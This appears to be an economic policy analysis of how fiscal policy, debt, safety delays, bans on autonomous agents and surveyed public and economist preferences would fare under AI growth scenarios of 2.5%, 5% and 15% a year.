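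American unemployment insurance would help displaced workers who are unemployed. It usually replaces about half of their former pay, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. It pays nothing to those who have taken a worse job. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) discusses wage insurance, which pays part of the difference between the old wage and the new one. The United States had a small wage insurance program for older workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, but its authorization lapsed in 2022.

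A universal basic income pays everyone, so its affordability depends much more on growth. Dynan and colleagues put the cost of $15,000 a year per person at more than $5 trillion. In 2030, that would be about 15% of GDP in the modest scenario and 11% in the extreme one, still more than the transfer to the workers who lost out. If growth then stayed at 15% a year for another ten years, the same payment would cost about 3% of GDP.

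### Public debt

The Congressional Budget Office, which makes the official American budget projections, expects federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036. It would reach 175% by 2056, according to the budget watchdog CRFB. Fortune (2026) reports that the projection assumes economic growth of 1.8% a year after 2026, including a small contribution from AI.

The debt ratio changes from one year to the next according to

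new ratio = old ratio × (1 + *r*) / (1 + *g*) + *d*,

where *r* is the interest rate after inflation, *g* is GDP growth and *d* is the deficit before interest payments, as a share of GDP. In 2036 the CBO expects spending of 24.4% of GDP and revenue of 17.8%, according to the American Action Forum. Interest accounts for 4.6 points of that spending, according to CRFB's *CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook*, which leaves a deficit before interest of 2%. Setting *d* to 2.1% and *r* to 1.6% for the whole decade reproduces the rise to 120%.

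The next table changes the growth rate for all ten years. In the first three columns of results, federal programs and tax revenue grow in line with GDP, except that some revenue is lost in the third column.

| Growth per year | Interest rates stay the same | Interest rates rise as much as growth | Rates rise, and income shifts from labor to capital | Rates rise, but federal programs don't grow with the economy |
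|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 113% | 120% | 121% | 113% |
| 5% | 91% | 120% | 124% | 90% |
| 15% | 42% | 120% | 136% | 30% |

Even ten years of 15% growth, which would make the economy four times as large, could leave the debt ratio higher than the CBO expects. If interest rates rise one point for each point of growth, the larger economy and the larger interest bill cancel out. The CBO assumes roughly this relationship for TFP growth. By the formula for interest rates with *η* at 2, rates would rise two points for each point of growth, and debt would reach 158% of GDP at 5% growth and about 330% at 15%. (These calculations apply the new rate to all debt at once. Old bonds keep their old rates until they mature, so a sudden boom would help more in its first few years.)

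The third column uses the fall in labor's share of income in the three Anthropic scenarios. Income that shifts from labor to capital is taxed at a rate 11 percentage points lower. This is the gap between two rates in Dynan and colleagues' paper, the 25.9% average federal tax rate for the richest fifth of households and the estimated 15% rate on capital income from AI.

In the last column, the government keeps to its planned spending while the economy outgrows it. This assumption accounts for most of the improvement in official-style projections. Dynan and colleagues add half a percentage point to annual TFP growth in most of the private economy and find that debt after 30 years is 39 percentage points of GDP lower than in the CBO's projection. Thirty of those points come from programs that shrink relative to the economy. They warn that part of this gain may not materialize, because Congress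 has kept most programs other than Social Security and health care roughly stable relative to GDP for decades. At 15% growth, the assumption is implausible. Programs that now cost about 20% of GDP would cost 6% ten years later, even though the government would have to pay soldiers and nurses competitive wages.

Debt can depend as much on who earns the extra income from AI as on how much there is. In one scenario, AI adds half a point to TFP growth, the richest fifth of households receive the gains through both wages and capital, and debt falls by 49 points. In another, AI adds a full point, but capital owners receive all the gains, and debt falls by the same amount. If wages had shared in the larger gain, debt would have fallen by 94 points.

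Other economists also expect AI to improve public finances less than its effect on growth suggests. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) find in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut annual deficits from roughly 6% of GDP to 2%. But more than half of that gain could disappear if people live longer, displaced workers need support, income moves to lightly taxed capital, interest rates rise, and an AI arms race raises defense spending. In their disruptive scenarios, about 6 million fewer people work by 2036, according to Fortune (2026).

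Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports a more favorable projection from the Budget Lab at Yale, in which debt levels off as a share of GDP if productivity grows 2.5% a year without mass unemployment.

Dynan and colleagues' scenarios add at most about one percentage point to GDP growth, so they are little help in judging a boom with growth of 5% or 15%. The table suggests that such a boom would make tax policy more urgent. A government that relied on taxing wages could run short of money despite the boom, while one that taxed capital or consumption could pay off much of its debt. A growth forecast alone doesn't justify borrowing more today in either case.

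### The cost of slowing AI down

Suppose AI is about to raise growth from 2% to 15% a year, and a safety rule delays the jump by three months. The economy spends a quarter of a year growing at the old rate, so later output is lower by

1 − (1.02 / 1.15)^0.25 = 3%.

The economy still reaches every level of output, only three months later. In today's American economy, 3% is about $900 billion a year.

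| Growth after the jump | Output lost after a three-month delay | Output lost after a one-year delay | Cut in extinction risk that would justify three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.02 points |
| 5% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 0.12 points |
| 15% | 3.0% | 11.3% | 0.5 points |

The last column is based on the assumption that people value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. Giving up 3% of consumption is then as bad for them as a 0.5% chance of losing the year. If the delay lowers the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point, it is worthwhile even if it postpones a 15% boom. The threshold would probably be lower in practice, because rich people gain less from another dollar and have more to lose by dying. It would be higher if AI were about to cure major diseases, because some people would die during the delay.

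The loss is also a maximum in one respect, because it assumes that a delay to AI development postpones the whole boom by the same amount. Dario Amodei's November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. During the wait, hospitals and banks could keep adopting existing models. But four 90-day waits would total about a year, and if each one delayed the whole boom by its full length, output at 15% growth would be 11% lower.

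Charles Jones calls the underlying choice the "AI dilemma." According to the summary in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), growth stays moderate and manageable if AI progress still depends on human labor, but explosive growth and loss of human control both become real possibilities if AI can multiply its own research workforce. A delay would therefore sacrifice the most growth in the scenario in the table's bottom row, but it could probably also prevent the most harm there.

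Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach a related conclusion about technologies that raise productivity but could cause a disaster. According to Sytsma, they find that gradual adoption can be best because it gives society time to learn about the risks. Faster growth strengthens this argument if a more powerful technology would also do more damage. The argument is weaker if nobody uses the extra time to learn, because a 90-day wait loses the same output with or without serious testing.

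Sytsma's own estimate of the value of timing is much less precise. In RAND's simulations, having AI agents that can copy themselves one year earlier is worth 60% of a year's GDP in the median case, but the range runs from 20% to 380%. Governments therefore can't use the growth models to determine the exact cost of a delay.

### Autonomous agents or tools

A stricter policy would allow AI tools that assist people but forbid agents that work on their own. RAND's model compares the two. In "Tool World," AI makes workers and researchers more productive, but the number of people still limits growth. In "Agent World," companies can also buy AI workers and AI researchers.

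Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for 2025 to 2045, drawing uncertain inputs at random. Tool World grows 2.0% a year. Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points faster on average but 2.6 points faster in the median run, because a few runs have extremely high growth. Those runs also explain why Agent World's GDP in 2045 is on average 3.6 times Tool World's. At the median growth rates, it would be about 65% larger.

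If growth with tools is 2%, the cost of forbidding agents for 20 years depends heavily on what agents would have done:

| Growth with agents | Output after 20 years with tools only, compared with agents |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 9% lower |
| 5% | 44% lower |
| 15% | 91% lower |

The case for a permanent restriction therefore depends on the growth forecast far more than the case for a short delay does. Sytsma's simulations suggest that the growth gap between an economy with AI agents and Tool World depends on how much of the research the agents take over. If agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, growth hardly improves. If they make up at least 90%, the economy grows more than 25 percentage points faster than Tool World by 2045.

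RAND's model assumes that developers have solved alignment, meaning that agents reliably do what people want. It also omits unemployment during the transition and does not explicitly limit the supply of electricity. It therefore estimates what agents could be worth if nothing went wrong, and does not account for the main reason to restrict them.

Sytsma then calculates that Tool World's other benefits, such as safety, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times 2025 GDP to make up for the lost output, depending on how risk-averse the planner is. Sytsma considers this a modest threshold when the alternative might be human extinction. The figures for the least risk-averse planner imply that a 10% chance of a catastrophe that ended all output would cancel the advantage of agents, even without counting lost lives or anything after 2045.

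The threshold is only as reliable as its inputs. The most important input is how many AI workers a given amount of computing power can run, which Sytsma varies by a factor of 1,000. Companies have also come to rely on agents since the 2025 report, so a tools-only policy would now require withdrawing systems already in use.

Some researchers favor the same policies whatever the growth rate. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, reject GDP growth as a goal for rich countries and propose capping resource use. They would see a forecast of 15% growth as another reason for limits, because they doubt that an economy can grow so fast without severe environmental damage. Someone who thinks AI could make production much cleaner would find this argument less convincing, but would still have to say how quickly AI could do so.

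### What economists and the public support

Karger and colleagues asked respondents about six policies. The two columns on the right give the median economist's estimate of each policy's effect in 2030, in percentage points, without assuming any particular speed of AI progress.

| Policy | Economists in favor | Public in favor | Effect on GDP growth | Effect on share of adults in the labor force |
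|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, up to $25,000 a year for two years | 71.8% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Unemployment benefits of 75% of pay for up to 18 months | 62.3% | 64.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Federal spending of 0.4% of GDP a year on AI research and infrastructure | 55.8% | 44.6% | +0.2 | 0 |
| UBI of $1,000 a month for every adult | 37.4% | 47.9% | 0 | −2 |
| Tax on heavy electricity use by AI | 30.5% | 55.2% | 0 | 0 |
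| Guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 57.1% | 0 | +1 |

Members of the public are four times as likely as economists to support a job guarantee, although the two groups forecast nearly the same growth. Their disagreement must come mostly from something else, such as how they think government programs work or how much they value having a job. A survey of 12,000 Americans cited by Dynan and colleagues suggests that the value placed on having a job is the better explanation. When asked about a future in which robots do almost all paid work, 39% preferred guaranteed public jobs and 31% preferred a monthly payment to every adult.

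The economists' own policy preferences don't match the effects they expect on GDP either. They expect the AI spending program to raise GDP most, but more of them support longer unemployment benefits, which they expect to have no effect on GDP.

Karger and colleagues asked about support for policies without specifying how fast AI would advance, so the results can't show which policies people would want in a boom. Some respondents wrote that rapid progress would make UBI inevitable. Several economists doubted that retraining could keep up if AI learned new jobs faster than people did. Retraining is therefore a safer choice at 2.5% growth than at 15%. Its record is mixed even in ordinary times, though Dynan and colleagues point to good results from programs that screen applicants and train them for industries with many local vacancies.

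### Acting before the growth rate is known

Dynan and colleagues warn that waiting for clear evidence may mean acting too late. When Chinese imports displaced American factory workers in the 2000s, much of the policy debate came after the damage was entrenched. If AI's gains go mainly to capital owners, those owners may also gain enough political power to block a later response.

They suggest starting some policies on a small scale and writing others into law with automatic triggers. The table applies that idea to the measures above.

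| Measure | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better data on AI use and job loss | At any growth rate | Cheap, and every other decision depends on it |
| Repairing the administration of unemployment insurance | At any growth rate | Useful in ordinary recessions too |
| Short waits for safety testing | At any growth rate | Cost at most about 3% of later output each |
| Borrowing more now because AI will raise revenue | Only with a reliable forecast | Even 15% growth may not lower the debt ratio |
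| A large, permanent UBI | Only with a reliable forecast | Cost falls from 15% of GDP to 3% if a boom lasts |
| A permanent ban on autonomous agents | Only with a forecast of both growth and risk | Could cost 9% or 91% of output after 20 years |
| Wage insurance and longer unemployment benefits | When job losses pass a set level | The need depends on displacement, not GDP |
| Higher capital taxes or public purchases of company shares | When capital's share of income passes a set level | Wages become a smaller tax base |

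A policy triggered by overall unemployment can miss a rise concentrated in certain occupations. In Anthropic's substantial scenario, overall unemployment reaches 4.6%, the same rate that CBO projects for 2026 in its ordinary outlook. That would not activate a policy with a 6% trigger, even though unemployment among office and professional workers rises from 2.9% to 4.5%. A trigger based on unemployment in those occupations could be set to activate the policy when such a rise occurs.

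Capital's share of income separates the scenarios better. By 2030 it rises from 40% to 40.6% in the modest scenario, 43.9% in the substantial one and 54.8% in the extreme one, so a three-point rise would trigger action in the last two but not the first. The law would have to refer to a change in the share, because the level depends on how the share is defined. Labor earns 60% of income in the Anthropic model but 55.5% on the measure Karger and colleagues use.

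GDP growth would be a worse trigger than either, because revisions and data center construction can distort it. Rules meant to prevent loss of control of AI shouldn't wait for any of these numbers. Tests of the AI systems would have to trigger those rules instead.
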